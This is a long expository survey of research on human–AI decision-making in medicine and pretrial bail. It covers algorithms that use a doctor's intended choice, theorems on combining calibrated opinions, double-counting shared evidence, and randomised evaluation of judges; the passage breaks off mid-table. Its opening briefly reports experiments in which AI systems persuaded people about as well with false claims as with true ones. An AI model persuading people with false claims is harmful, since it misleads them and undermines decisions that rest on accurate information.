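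These results do not show that a chatbot could talk a doctor or a judge out of a sound decision. The participants were volunteers in online surveys giving opinions on public policy. They had no patient in front of them, no file to check claims against, and nobody to hold them accountable for the result. Knowledge may offer some protection, since AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. But that lead does not show how well experts would resist either kind of persuader.

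The experiments may understate the problem for professionals in one respect. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about political opinions, but a judge who rules minutes after reading the advice decides while the effect is strongest.

A person can be persuaded and still decide on her own grounds. A doctor who changes her mind because a program points out a drug interaction, which she then looks up, has a better reason for her decision. But the finding that false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones is worrying. If that also holds for professionals, a doctor's agreement may depend on how much the program writes, whether or not it is right. Shorter and slower messages would give her more time to check, but they would not make the program harmless, since the AI system under those limits was still as persuasive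 as the coached debaters.

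## Can a person's intended choice improve what an algorithm learns?

If advice can sway a person's judgement, a designer may want to record that judgement before giving the advice. Suppose two patients have identical records, and a doctor would treat one but not the other. She may have noticed something missing from the records, such as how frail one of them looks. If so, her *intended choice*, meaning what she would do if left alone, reflects some of her private information. An algorithm can use that choice even if she could not say what she noticed.

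### Learning from bad instincts

An intended choice can be informative even when it is a poor one. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) shows this with an invented casino. In a *bandit* problem, a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs and learns from the results. An *unobserved confounder* is a hidden factor that affects both the choice and the result.

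The casino has two slot machines that detect whether a gambler is drunk. Their payouts depend on this and on whether their lights are blinking. The same two factors determine which machine a gambler is drawn to, although gamblers don't realise it. The four combinations of these factors are equally common.

| Situation | Chance of winning on machine 1 | Chance of winning on machine 2 | Intended machine |
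|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, lights off | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Sober, lights blinking | 0.50 | 0.10 | 2 |
| Drunk, lights off | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2 |
| Drunk, lights blinking | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1 |

Gamblers who choose their own machine win 15% of the time on either machine. An inspector who assigns gamblers to machines at random finds that both pay out 30% of the time. Neither set of results favours one machine, so a standard learning algorithm does no better than choosing at random. But a gambler who always switches away from the machine he first intended to play wins 45% of the time.

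Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl therefore propose comparing the options separately for each intended choice, for example by comparing how often people about to play machine 1 would win on machine 1 and on machine 2. In their simulations of 1,000 plays, a standard algorithm fell about 150 wins short of an ideal player who could observe both hidden factors. An algorithm that also took the intended choice into account fell only 11 short, and one that started with data on how gamblers fared when left alone fell about 1 short. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, the earlier data supply only the payoffs of following one's intention, so the algorithm has to learn by trial the payoffs of going against it.

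### Two groups of patients

Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2024), in *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, develop the idea for medicine. Statisticians call a rule for assigning treatment a *regime* and the intended choice the *natural treatment value*. A *superoptimal regime* is the best rule that uses both the records X and the intended choice. The intended choice is the D₀ of McLaughlin and Spiess's model, so for a patient with record x whom she would give treatment i, the rule picks the decision d with the highest value of

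E[Y(d) | X = x, D₀ = i],

the average outcome under d among patients with that record and that intended choice.

In a hypothetical example, patients fall into two groups of equal size, and their records show which group each patient is in. The doctor would treat half of the patients in each group.

| Patients | Recover if treated | Recover if untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1, doctor would treat | 0.7 | 0.4 |
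| Group 1, doctor would not treat | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Group 2, whatever the doctor intends | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In group 1, treating everyone gives an average outcome of 0.5 and treating nobody gives 0.45, so an algorithm that has only the records treats everyone. In group 2 it treats nobody. The doctor chooses well in group 1, but in group 2 her choices are unrelated to who would benefit, and she harms the half she treats.

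| Who or what decides | Group 1 | Group 2 | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule from the records | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| Doctor alone | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.525 |
| Best rule from the records and the intended choice | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The superoptimal rule follows the doctor in group 1 and treats nobody in group 2. It performs better than the records rule, even though the doctor performs worse than the records rule across all patients. Her overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether her opinion can improve a rule.

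### Why the best such rule cannot do worse

A rule that takes the doctor's intended choice as an input can ignore it, which gives the records rule, or always copy it, which gives the doctor's own decisions. The designer can pick either of these rules or any other that takes this input, so the best available rule is at least as good as both. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, prove the corresponding result for bandits and extend the method to sequences of decisions.

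If the intended choice adds no information about outcomes beyond what the records contain, the superoptimal rule and the records rule are identical. The two rules can also coincide when the intended choice does add information, so *Stochastic interventions, sensitivity analysis, and optimal transport* (2024) goes slightly too far in stating that the superoptimal rule is then guaranteed to outperform the records rule. Suppose patients the doctor would treat recover with probability 0.7 if treated and 0.4 if not, while the other patients recover with probability 0.6 if treated and 0.5 if not. The intended choice then predicts recovery, but treatment is better for both groups, so both rules treat everyone.

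A records rule learned from hospital data usually rests on the assumption that no hidden factor affected both treatment and recovery. If the assumption holds, the rule is sure to do at least as well as the doctors. Stensrud and colleagues conclude that when doctors argue with statisticians, a doctor who claims to do better because she sees more is disputing this assumption. If taking her intended choice into account improves results, she has a point, and the hospital has a reason to find out what she sees and start recording it.

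For each record, the superoptimal rule does one of three things: it applies the records rule, follows the doctor, or does the opposite of what she intends. The gamblers needed the last of these. Stensrud and colleagues give the example of the nineteenth-century physician Ignaz Semmelweis. In their account, doctors sent women to prestigious teaching wards when they expected complications, but those women died more often of childbed fever because physicians there operated with unwashed hands after autopsies. Reversing the admissions would have saved lives, but learning to wash hands was more valuable. If a rule keeps reversing people's choices, somebody should investigate why those choices are wrong.

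### Combining a trial with ordinary practice

The designer needs to know how patients would have fared under the treatment their doctor did not intend. Hospital data never show this, and an ordinary trial does not record what the doctor intended. But when there are only two possible treatments, the designer can work it out by combining the hospital and trial data.

In group 1, a trial that assigned treatment at random would find that 0.5 of treated patients and 0.45 of untreated ones recover. Hospital data would show that doctors treat half of the group, and that 0.7 of those they treat and 0.5 of those they leave untreated recover. The trial's 0.45 is an average over patients the doctor would have treated and patients she would not. The hospital data already give the figure for the latter, 0.5, so

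0.45 = ½ × 0.5 + ½ × E[Y(0) | D₀ = 1],

and the unknown term must be 0.4. In the same way, 0.5 = ½ × 0.7 + ½ × E[Y(1) | D₀ = 0] gives 0.3. In general, among patients with the same record,

E[Y(d) | D₀ ≠ d] = (E[Y(d)] − P(D₀ = d) × E[Y | D₀ = d]) / P(D₀ ≠ d).

E[Y(d)] comes from the trial, and the other terms on the right-hand side come from ordinary practice. The calculation requires that both sets of patients come from the same population and that doctors sometimes choose each option. It fails with three treatments because the trial average for one treatment combines one known figure with two unknown ones.

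Stensrud and colleagues also show that, when the doctor intends to treat, the rule can be applied with one comparison. It assigns treatment unless untreated patients in the trial recovered more often than her own patients overall. In group 2, her patients recover at a rate of 0.45 and the trial's untreated patients at 0.6, so the rule withholds the treatment she intended. The comparison works because leaving everyone untreated differs from her practice only for the patients she would have treated.

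A *patient preference trial* can provide all the data at once. In one arm patients get the treatment, in another they do not, and in the third the doctor or patient chooses. If the researchers also ask everyone's preference before assigning them to an arm, they can directly compare outcomes for each intention, however many treatments there are.

Without a trial, the estimates can be very uncertain. Stensrud and colleagues studied prompt admission to intensive care using resampled data on 13,011 patients from British hospitals. They used bed occupancy as an instrument, assuming that it affected survival only through admission.

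| Rule | Estimated seven-day survival | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Existing practice | 0.86 | 0.85–0.86 |
| Records only | 0.93 | 0.40–1.00 |
| Records and intended choice | 0.97 | 0.77–1.00 |
| Records, intended choice and bed occupancy | 0.98 | 0.77–1.00 |

The intervals are so wide that either new rule could be worse than existing practice. The last row includes bed occupancy because it affects what a doctor's "yes" means. If she admits everyone when beds are free but only the most severe cases when beds are scarce, a "yes" on a busy day is much stronger evidence that the patient is in danger.

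The study also shows that intentions are hard to infer from past decisions. Some patients may have missed prompt admission because there was no bed, in which case the data record a "no" where the doctor would have said "yes". If a hospital later asked doctors what they intended, the rule would receive a different kind of input from the one it had learned from.

### When intentions lose their meaning

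The guarantee depends on people forming their intentions as they did when the designer collected the data. Stensrud and colleagues warn that this may change once people know that an algorithm uses their intentions. In the casino, a gambler who learned that the rule always reverses his choice could name the machine he did not want. The rule would then send him to the one he did want, and he would again win 15% of the time.

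Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026) note in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* that a person who cannot act on an intention has little incentive to state it or even to think about it. Her stated intentions may become even less reliable if the algorithm has repeatedly overruled her.

The doctor in the two-group example has no reason to lie, because the rule does what she asks in group 1 and ignores her in group 2. But she may get used to being ignored and stop examining patients before she answers. If her answers in group 1 became no better than coin tosses, recovery there would fall to 0.475 and the overall rate to 0.5375, below the 0.55 from using the records alone.

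### Letting the person decide until a chosen moment

Laurendeau and colleagues' answer is the *initiation regime*, which applies when a patient needs a series of decisions. At the first visit, the doctor chooses as she normally would. The algorithm then uses her choice and the records to determine whether to keep that choice or override it. If it keeps the choice, the process repeats at the next visit. Once the algorithm overrides a choice, it makes all later decisions using the growing records and the doctor's choices up to and including the one it overrode, so she no longer has to be asked what she intends.

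The moment of takeover can differ from patient to patient. The designer finds it by working backwards from the last visit, as in a Markov decision process. The algorithm therefore uses only intentions that the doctor formed while her choice could still take effect.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that at the first visit the doctor makes the right choice for 80% of patients and the algorithm for 60%, because the records contain little information. By the second visit, test results are available, and the algorithm is right for 80% of patients and the doctor for 60%. If the two decisions do not affect each other, the doctor alone or the algorithm alone would average 1.4 right choices per patient. Leaving the first visit to the doctor and the second to the algorithm would average 1.6.

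Laurendeau and colleagues prove that the best initiation regime does at least as well as both the doctor and the best rule based on the records, and in some situations does strictly better. It can't do worse because the possible regimes include one where the algorithm never takes over, which leaves every decision to the doctor, and one where it applies the records rule from the start. A rule that used the doctor's intentions at every visit could do better still, but the designer would have to know what she would intend after the algorithm had overruled her.

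Some medical practice already works this way. Laurendeau and colleagues cite a 1998 trial in which a computer program chose doses of blood-thinning drugs. For 79% of the patients assigned to the program, doctors chose the doses during the first three weeks, until the program had enough history for them to trust it. This group met its blood-clotting targets better than the group that doctors treated throughout. Doctors treating childhood leukaemia likewise adjust the first phase of treatment at their discretion, and a test at the end of that phase largely determines the later treatment.

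This answer fails when there is only one decision to make, because an initiation regime is then just a superoptimal regime and the original objection applies in full. Even with several decisions, a doctor whom the algorithm usually overrules at the first visit has as little reason to think carefully as before. The approach best suits cases where the person's early choices are usually followed.

It also needs unusual data. With more than one decision, combining an ordinary trial with hospital data is not enough, because neither shows what happens when a doctor chooses the first treatment and the next is assigned at random. Laurendeau and colleagues propose a trial that patients can enter at any visit. Their doctor chooses their treatments before they enter, and each later treatment is assigned at random. For two yes-or-no decisions, this takes seven arms instead of the usual four. Studies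 that follow a large group of patients and later offer a treatment to some of them at random can provide similar data, if they record the earlier treatments.

Laurendeau and colleagues applied the method to simulated patients with chronic back pain, modelled on a real trial. At the first visit the choice was between a drug and self-care, and three months later between exercise with manual therapy and a psychological therapy. The algorithm learned from data on 1,630 simulated patients, and the researchers tested it on another 20,000. They also ran a version in which they changed how a hidden factor influences the effect of treatment. These are the average scores with the trial design just described, where higher is better:

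| Simulation | Doctor alone | Best rule from the records | Initiation regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.80 | 9.88 | 10.10 |
| Changed hidden factor | 8.64 | 10.55 | 11.23 |

The differences between the initiation regime and the alternatives are larger than chance would explain. But the real pain scale stops at 10, so the scores cannot be read as degrees of relief. The researchers also gave the algorithm statistical models of the correct form, which nobody has in a real clinic. The simulation confirms that the method can recover the benefit when a hidden factor makes the doctor's choices informative, but it does not show whether real back-pain specialists have such information.

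### Judgement without the final say

Superoptimal and initiation regimes use the doctor's judgement but do not let her make the final decision. In group 1 she gets what she wants only because the rule allows it. Her only input is a "yes" or "no", and its effect depends on the average results of similar cases. Suppose she discovers that a patient in group 2 has a rare infection that the treatment cures. She would say "treat" with complete confidence, but the rule would disregard her answer because her past answers in that group were uninformative. With open options, she could treat the patient.

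*Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) objects that overruling a patient's or doctor's decision is often impossible or unethical in clinical settings. It proposes learning from whether patients took the treatment they were assigned, which gives partial information about hidden differences between them. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee describe a trade-off between optimality and autonomy and offer a planning method for balancing the two. The conflict is milder when a person applies the rule to her own intentions, because she keeps the final say. In the original casino story, for example, the gambler himself compares following his instinct with going against it.

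Stensrud and colleagues describe a way to give doctors the same chance. The algorithm shows its recommendation for each possible intention, and the doctor does not have to reveal her own. For a patient in group 1, it would advise the doctor to do whatever she already intends. For a patient in group 2, it would advise her not to treat, even if she had planned to.

The guarantee then no longer holds, since it covers only the rule as written, and any override changes the rule. In the example, suppose the doctor follows the advice in group 1 but gives up her plan to treat in group 2 only a fraction p of the time. The overall recovery rate is 0.525 + 0.075p, so she must give up that plan at least a third of the time to match the automation benchmark of 0.55. This assumes that her intentions in group 1 stay as good as they were before she saw the advice. A doctor who reads "do whatever you intend"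 might examine the next patient less carefully, or she might take it as a reason to trust her judgment in group 2 as well. Stensrud and colleagues say that researchers would have to record what doctors intend both before and after they see the algorithm's output to find out whether it changes their intentions.

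## Is a person with good advice bound to decide better?

Adding a doctor's intended choice as an input cannot make Stensrud and colleagues' rule worse, because the rule can always ignore that choice. Under certain conditions, advice likewise cannot leave a doctor worse off, because she can ignore it too. Several recent papers work out what happens when one of these conditions fails.

### Why free advice should never hurt

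Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define the value of advice A to someone who already has the information H as

v(A | H) = L(H) − L(H, A),

where L is the lowest expected loss she can achieve with the information in brackets. This value can't be negative. Anything she could do with H alone she can still do when she has A as well, so L(H, A) is at most L(H). She could also copy the advice every time, so she does at least as well as the automation benchmark. Both guarantees hold on average, and a particular piece of advice may still mislead her.

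Advice can be valuable to a doctor even when it would be worthless on its own. In an example from Amin and colleagues, one person in 1,000 has a disease. The doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of the people who have it and wrongly flag 1% of those who don't, and their errors are independent. If only one of them has looked at a patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5%. If both flag it, the chance is 83%. Suppose that treatment is worthwhile only above 50%. Working alone, neither the doctor nor the AI system would treat anyone, but together they would treat about 59 people in every 100,000, of whom 49 would be ill. Conversely, a system that helps a novice a great deal may hardly help an expert who reads the same X-ray as it does.

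The guarantee holds only if the decision maker knows how the advice, her own information and the truth are related, including who tends to be right when she and the algorithm disagree. She must also want the outcome that the designer measures and, unlike McLaughlin and Spiess's reluctant judge, face no penalty for deviating. Finally, the advice must not depend on how she will use it.

### Two reliable opinions and no safe way to combine them

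In practice, people know at best how reliable each individual opinion is. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that this is not enough to guarantee a better decision. They consider two or more agents, such as a doctor and an algorithm, who each give a calibrated probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. A *collaboration strategy* is a deterministic function that turns these probabilities into a single yes or no, for example by rounding their average or following the more confident agent. Accuracy is the share of correct answers, and an agent working alone says "yes" when its probability is above 50%.

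Peng and colleagues call a strategy *reliable* if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate agent in every setting. They call it *non-collaborative* if it always gives the answer of one particular agent whenever all the probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. (If that agent's probability is exactly 50%, the strategy must give the same answer each time.) They prove that every reliable strategy is non-collaborative. Any strategy that makes real use of both agents' opinions will therefore, in some settings, be less accurate than either agent alone.

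The proof starts from a disagreement, looks at how the strategy resolves it, and builds a setting where that answer is wrong. Take averaging, and suppose one agent says 80% and the other 40%. The average is 60%, so the strategy answers "ill". The construction then gives a hospital with these 34 patients:

| Patients | Truth | Doctor | Algorithm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | healthy | 80% | 40% | 60% |
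| 12 | ill | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| 2 | ill | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| 3 | healthy | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| 12 | ill | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | ill | 40% | 100% | 70% |

The doctor's probabilities are calibrated. She gives 15 patients an 80% chance of being ill, and 12 of them are. She gives five patients a 40% chance, and two are ill, and she gives 14 patients a 100% chance, and all are ill. The algorithm's figures are the same, though not always for the same patients. If patients are diagnosed as ill when their probability is above 50%, the doctor and the algorithm each make five mistakes alone. Averaging their probabilities leads to six mistakes, because six healthy patients get 80% from one and 40% from the other, which averages to 60%.

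A strategy that answers "healthy" to 80% and 40% would get all 34 patients right. But the same construction also gives a second hospital, where the agents split 80–40 on eight of the 22 patients, all of whom are ill. The other 14 patients are healthy, and for each of them one agent says 0% and the other says 40% or 80%. Both agents are again calibrated and make five mistakes each. The same strategy makes eight mistakes here, while averaging makes none.

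This is why the theorem doesn't contradict the benchmark. The benchmark assumes the doctor knows which hospital she works in and can choose the best strategy for it. The theorem is about a strategy that has to be safe in every hospital, and calibration doesn't tell her which one she is in.

The theorem does not rule out one form of collaboration, in which the doctor defers to the algorithm when it is certain and decides every other case herself. This works because a calibrated agent that gives a probability of 0% or 100% is always right, whatever the other agent predicts. In the first hospital, this corrects two of the doctor's five mistakes. Being 95% sure is not enough, because the algorithm may be right far less than 95% of the time in the cases where the doctor disagrees with it. Few real systems can justifiably give probabilities of 0% or 100%, so this exception is narrow.

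The theorem covers only deterministic strategies. A doctor who tossed a coin to decide whose answer to follow would on average be at least as accurate as the worse of the two. The theorem also applies only when answers are scored as right or wrong. Peng and colleagues point out that if the measure is squared error, the average of the two probabilities never does worse than the worse agent. Finally, the theorem is a worst-case result, so it does not show how often averaging fails in real hospitals.

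### How much does she need to know?

Peng and colleagues identify two kinds of knowledge that make successful collaboration possible. One is knowing that the agents' errors are independent, which Condorcet assumed in his eighteenth-century result that a majority of jurors is right more often than any one of them. The other is a record of past cases that contains both the opinions and the truth.

Such records can take a long time to collect. A language model can forecast the results of a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but a scientist has to run the experiments to find out whether the forecasts were right. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, model someone in this position. She knows how accurate her own forecasts are and how closely the AI's forecasts resemble hers. All she knows about how the AI's forecasts relate to the truth is that the covariance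 between them, a measure of how far they move together, is at least δ (delta).

If all the quantities follow normal distributions and her own forecasts are already well scaled, she can lean towards the AI's forecast and be sure of reducing her squared error exactly when

γ < δ(1 − ρ²).

Here γ (gamma) is the largest covariance she considers possible between her errors and the AI's, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between her forecasts and the truth. If the errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, the condition always holds. If they tend to go in the same direction, the condition is harder to meet the better she forecasts. With ρ = 0.5, γ can be up to 75% of δ, but with ρ = 0.9 it can be at most 19%. Someone who knew the full relationship would not need this condition, because any new information in the AI's forecast would help her.

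Byun and Wilder then measured how closely people's errors matched those of GPT-5, a language model released in 2025. The correlation was 0.22 for 43 social science survey experiments and 0.96 for the ForecastBench forecasting questions. The second figure needs caution because the raw human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.514, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every yes-or-no question. The data or their scale may be unusual. Prompts that asked the model to look for what people miss left the correlation positive, except that a prompt for contrarian reasoning lowered it to −0.34 on the survey experiments. With that prompt, combining the human and model forecasts reduced the squared error by about 6%.

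Once the truth is known, checking for complementarity is a matter of counting. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, consider a person who records her own answer, sees the AI's and then decides. Assume that she never departs from an answer they both gave. She then does better than both her first answers and the AI's if and only if two things are true:

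- when she keeps her own answer against the AI's, she is right more often than wrong, and
- when she switches to the AI's answer, she is right more often than wrong.

Otherwise, cases where both were wrong and she was right also count in her favour, and cases where both were right and she was wrong count against her.

In one study, 12 radiologists classified knee injuries from scans with advice from an AI. When the AI disagreed with them, they kept their own answer 440 times and were right in 202 of those cases. They switched 67 times and were right in 46. Their final accuracy was 77%, compared with 76% for their first answers and 80% for the AI. Campagner and colleagues suggest that a "dominance trap" explains results like this, in which a strong AI system makes people less willing to correct it. The counts suggest a different problem, since the radiologists kept their answer 91% of the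 time when they were right and the AI was wrong, but switched only 16% of the time when the AI was right and they were wrong.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A person may also think she knows how the two sources fit together and be mistaken. The benchmark gives the most she can gain from advice. For squared error and some related measures, Amin and colleagues prove that her actual gain is

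v(A | H) − (the loss from using the advice imperfectly).

If the second term is larger than the first, the advice harms the decision maker. The paper applies this to *correlation neglect*, the habit of treating two sources as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. For example, a doctor may see a worrying test result and then take an algorithm's warning as confirmation, although the algorithm based its warning on the same test.

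In their model, the doctor and the AI system each know some of a large collection of equally informative facts about a quantity, and each reports the average of what those facts suggest. The *overlap* λ (lambda) is the share of the AI's facts that the doctor already has. The doctor knows how accurate each source is, but ignores the overlap. Her expected squared error is then

1/T + 2λτ_A/T²,

where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A. Each τ (tau) is a *precision*, meaning one divided by a variance. τ₀ measures how much anyone knows at the start, τ_H how informative the doctor's facts are and τ_A how informative the AI's are.

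Suppose the doctor has 12 facts, which together are as informative as what she knew at the start, so τ₀ = τ_H = 1. Two thirds of the AI's facts are among these 12. The table shows how the expected squared error changes as the AI system improves.

| AI's facts (already known to the doctor) | Doctor alone | AI alone | Doctor who ignores the overlap | Doctor who allows for the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
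| 6 (4) | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
| 12 (8) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 |
| 15 (10) | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.465 | 0.432 |

In the first row, the doctor behaves as if she had 18 separate facts when there are only 14. The advice could have reduced her error by 0.017, but double-counting adds 0.024, so her error is slightly higher than it would be without the advice. Amin and colleagues call this *impairment*. In the second row, the advice improves on her unaided decisions, which they call *augmentation*. She also does better than the AI system, so this is a case of complementarity. In the third row, she still gains from the advice, but the AI system alone does better than she does with its help, which they call *automation*.

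With these numbers, the advice starts to help once the AI system has more than 8 facts, and the system does better alone once it has 14. The general pattern depends on the overlap. If λ is below one half, advice always helps, however weak the AI system is. Above one half, a weak system does harm. And if λ exceeds

½ + τ_H/(2(τ₀ + τ_H)),

which is 0.75 here, the doctor with advice is never the best choice. The better decision maker is then either the doctor alone or the AI system alone, whichever is more accurate.

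Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the best choice as AI systems improve, unless people learn to use them better. This also depends on how much evidence an AI system has access to. With an overlap of 10% in the same example, the system would have to be almost six times as informative as the doctor to do better alone than she does with its advice. If most of the relevant facts come from talking to patients and nobody records them, it may never become that informative. The conclusion also depends on the doctor's mistake, because if she allowed for the overlap, the AI system alone could never do better than she does with its advice.

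### An accurate prediction and one wrong belief

Under the benchmark, someone who reasons perfectly can still decide badly if they start from a false belief. Suppose a model predicts that a cancer patient has two months to live. If the patients in its training data received little treatment, heavy treatment might still help this one. If they received heavy treatment, it may be kinder to focus on relieving symptoms. In *2-Step Agent*, Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues (2026) study how a doctor could use such a prediction to learn about the treatment itself. She first updates her beliefs about past patients and about how well the treatment works, then uses those beliefs to choose a dose.

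Their main simulation is simple enough to follow by hand. A patient's survival in months is

12 − 0.1 × weight + effect × dose,

plus some random variation, and the true effect is one month per unit of the drug. In the past, patients who weighed 80 kg received 12 units on average, so an accurate model predicts 12 − 8 + 12 = 16 months for a new patient of that weight. The model's inputs don't include the dose. The doctor has to choose between 10 and 20 units, and she gives the higher dose only if she expects it to add more than five months.

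Suppose she is right about the effect but is convinced that past patients received 30 units. Without the prediction, she expects the higher dose to add 10 months and gives it, so the patient's expected survival is 24 months. With the prediction, she reasons that the patient would live four months untreated, so past treatment must have added 12. That is 0.4 months per unit over 30 units, so she expects the higher dose to add only four months. Although the prediction is accurate and her reasoning is valid, she gives the lower dose, and the patient's expected survival falls by 10 months, to 14.

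The same prediction can also correct a mistake. Suppose a doctor knows that past patients received 12 units but believes each unit adds only 0.3 months. Without the prediction, she would choose the lower dose. She learns from the prediction that 12 units added 12 months, and she switches to the higher dose.

Nyberg and colleagues found both patterns in their simulations. The doctor was somewhat unsure of all these quantities, and they made one of her beliefs false at a time. When the model had the wrong form, a false belief about the weights of past patients could do harm too. They assume that she updates her beliefs perfectly, knows which factors influence which, and sees a single prediction. All the relationships are linear and all the data are simulated.

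The doctor's mistake must also be large to cause harm. In the example, she chooses the wrong dose only if she believes past patients received more than 24 units, twice the true figure, and is so sure of this that the prediction doesn't change her mind. A less certain doctor would consider both possible explanations, that the drug is weaker than she thought or that past doses were lower. Calibration doesn't prevent the harm, because the model is right about what happened under past practice but doesn't show what a different dose would do. The remedy is for developers to tell doctors how the patients in the training data were treated, as reporting guidelines for medical prediction models now recommend.

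### When advice ends the investigation

A doctor can also make worse decisions with advice even when she understands it perfectly, because it may change how hard she looks for herself. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models a doctor who receives advice without effort and then chooses how much more information to gather. The model measures her effort by how much uncertainty this further information removes. She weighs that effort against the benefit of a better decision, but the researchers judge the result by the decision alone.

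Let G(p) be the average quality of her decisions if she starts from the belief p and investigates as much as she finds worthwhile. Advice replaces her starting belief with one of several others, which average out to the original. Chen and colleagues prove that advice never lowers the quality of her decisions if and only if G is *convex*, meaning that its average over any such set of beliefs is at least its value at the average belief. They also prove that G is always convex when there are only two possibilities, such as ill or healthy, though it may not be when there are three.

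In one example, 10% of patients have a severe illness and gain 3 from treatment, 30% have a mild condition and gain 1, and 60% have a condition that makes treatment harmful and lose 3. Leaving a patient untreated counts as 0. An algorithm identifies every severe case without error.

| | Quality of decisions | Effort | Quality minus effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor without advice | 0.364 | 0.244 | 0.120 |
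| Doctor with advice | 0.300 | 0 | 0.300 |

Without advice, the doctor investigates, partly because finding severe cases is so important, and she discovers some mild cases along the way. With advice, she treats the severe cases immediately. The possible gain from finding mild cases among the remaining patients is too small to justify the effort, so she treats none of them. She is better off by her own standard, but the quality of her decisions drops by 18%.

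Somewhat better advice would not necessarily solve this. The algorithm might give a complete diagnosis for a random fraction of patients and identify only severe cases among the rest. Decisions would then be as good as without any advice only if that fraction reached about 21%. In another example, advice draws a doctor's attention away from three urgent categories towards a routine one, and quality falls by only 0.6%. When the task is to sort patients into categories and every category matters equally, advice never lowers quality, at least with the entropy-based measure of effort that both examples use.

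Under that measure, advice also never leaves the doctor worse off by her own standard. Under some other measures it can, which seems to contradict the benchmark. In these models, the effort a test takes depends on what she already believes, so advice can make the same test take more effort. She can ignore the advice when she decides, but she can't avoid its effect on the effort.

### Would taking away the final say help?

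Most of these losses would remain if the person had to follow the algorithm, so they don't come from her freedom to decide. When the AI system has six facts, the doctor who double-counts has an error of 0.507, and following the system would raise it to 0.667. She would do better to have no advice, or to learn how much of it she already knows. When the system has 15 facts, following it would reduce her error from 0.465 to 0.444, but she would reduce it to 0.432 if she allowed for the overlap. Her loss comes from her mistake in using the advice. The doctor who was wrong about past doses could not hand over her decision, because the model she uses predicts survival and doesn't choose a dose.

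In Peng and colleagues' hospitals, the decision maker lacks information that she cannot work out by thinking carefully. Requiring her to always follow the algorithm would keep her from doing worse than both opinions, but it would also rule out the perfect scores that were possible in each hospital. A record of both opinions and the outcomes would let her reach those scores and keep the final say.

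The doctor who stops investigating makes no mistake by her own standard. Her loss does come from her freedom to decide how much effort a case deserves. But obliging her to follow the algorithm would change nothing, because it recommends treating only the severe cases, which she already does. A hospital that wanted the mild cases treated would have to make the tests easier for her or require her to do them.

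The cheap-talk game shows most clearly how having the final say can leave a decision maker worse off. The doctor reasons faultlessly, but unless her interests and the drug company's conflict greatly, she would do better to let the company choose the dose. The benchmark does not cover her because it assumes the advice is fixed, whereas the company decides what to reveal knowing that she is free to correct its advice.

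## How do people use the final say in practice?

Researchers need to judge people's overrides to find out how well they use the final say, but the evidence is often missing. When a judge releases a defendant, his later conduct goes on record, but when she imposes bail, nobody learns what he would have done without it. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*, because the decisions determine which outcomes researchers can observe.

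A 2024 post on a statistics blog, *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making*, argues that anyone who calls people's decisions flawed must first make clear what the best decision would have been. This means specifying the possible states of the world, the information people have about them, the available actions and a rule for scoring the results.

### Counting mistakes that nobody can see

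Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, partly address the problem of missing outcomes by randomising whether a judge sees the algorithm's recommendation in each case. The judge still decides every case, so the method works even where the law requires a human decision.

They define mistakes by Y(0), which here means what a defendant would do if released without bail. A *false negative* is a release followed by a new crime. A *false positive* is bail for someone who would not have committed one. The total loss is

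share of false negatives + ℓ × share of false positives,

where ℓ is how bad a needless bail order is compared with a release that leads to a crime.

Nobody can observe the share of false positives, but researchers can work out how advice changes it. Because the assignment is random, the cases with and without advice contain the same proportion of harmless people, apart from chance. Each of these people gets either release or bail. If advice leads the judge to release three more of them, it must also lead to three fewer needless bail orders. Here is an example with invented numbers:

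| Per 100 defendants | Judge alone | Judge with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released, new crime | 15 | 14 |
| Released, no new crime | 55 | 58 |
| Given bail | 30 | 28 |

The advice prevents one false negative and three false positives, even though nobody knows how many of the people given bail were harmless.

Comparing the judge with the algorithm alone is harder, since the algorithm never decides a case in the trial. When the algorithm recommended bail and the judge released the defendant, the outcome shows which of them was right. When the algorithm recommended release and the judge imposed bail, the outcome of release is unknown, so the researchers calculate a range from the best possibility to the worst. The range is narrow if such cases are rare.

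The framework does not account for whether bail prevents crime. It counts imposing bail as correct even for defendants who would commit a crime with or without it.

### A judge in Wisconsin

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this method to a pretrial experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, which Raji and Liu also used for their simulations. The algorithm was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores defendants on their age and criminal history. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation of cash bail or release on a signature. The data are interim results for 1,891 first arrests, updated slightly since researchers first analysed them in 2020.

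The counts in the preprint, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), give the following rates of cash bail:

| The algorithm recommended | Recommendation hidden from the judge | Recommendation shown to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 14.9% | 11.4% |
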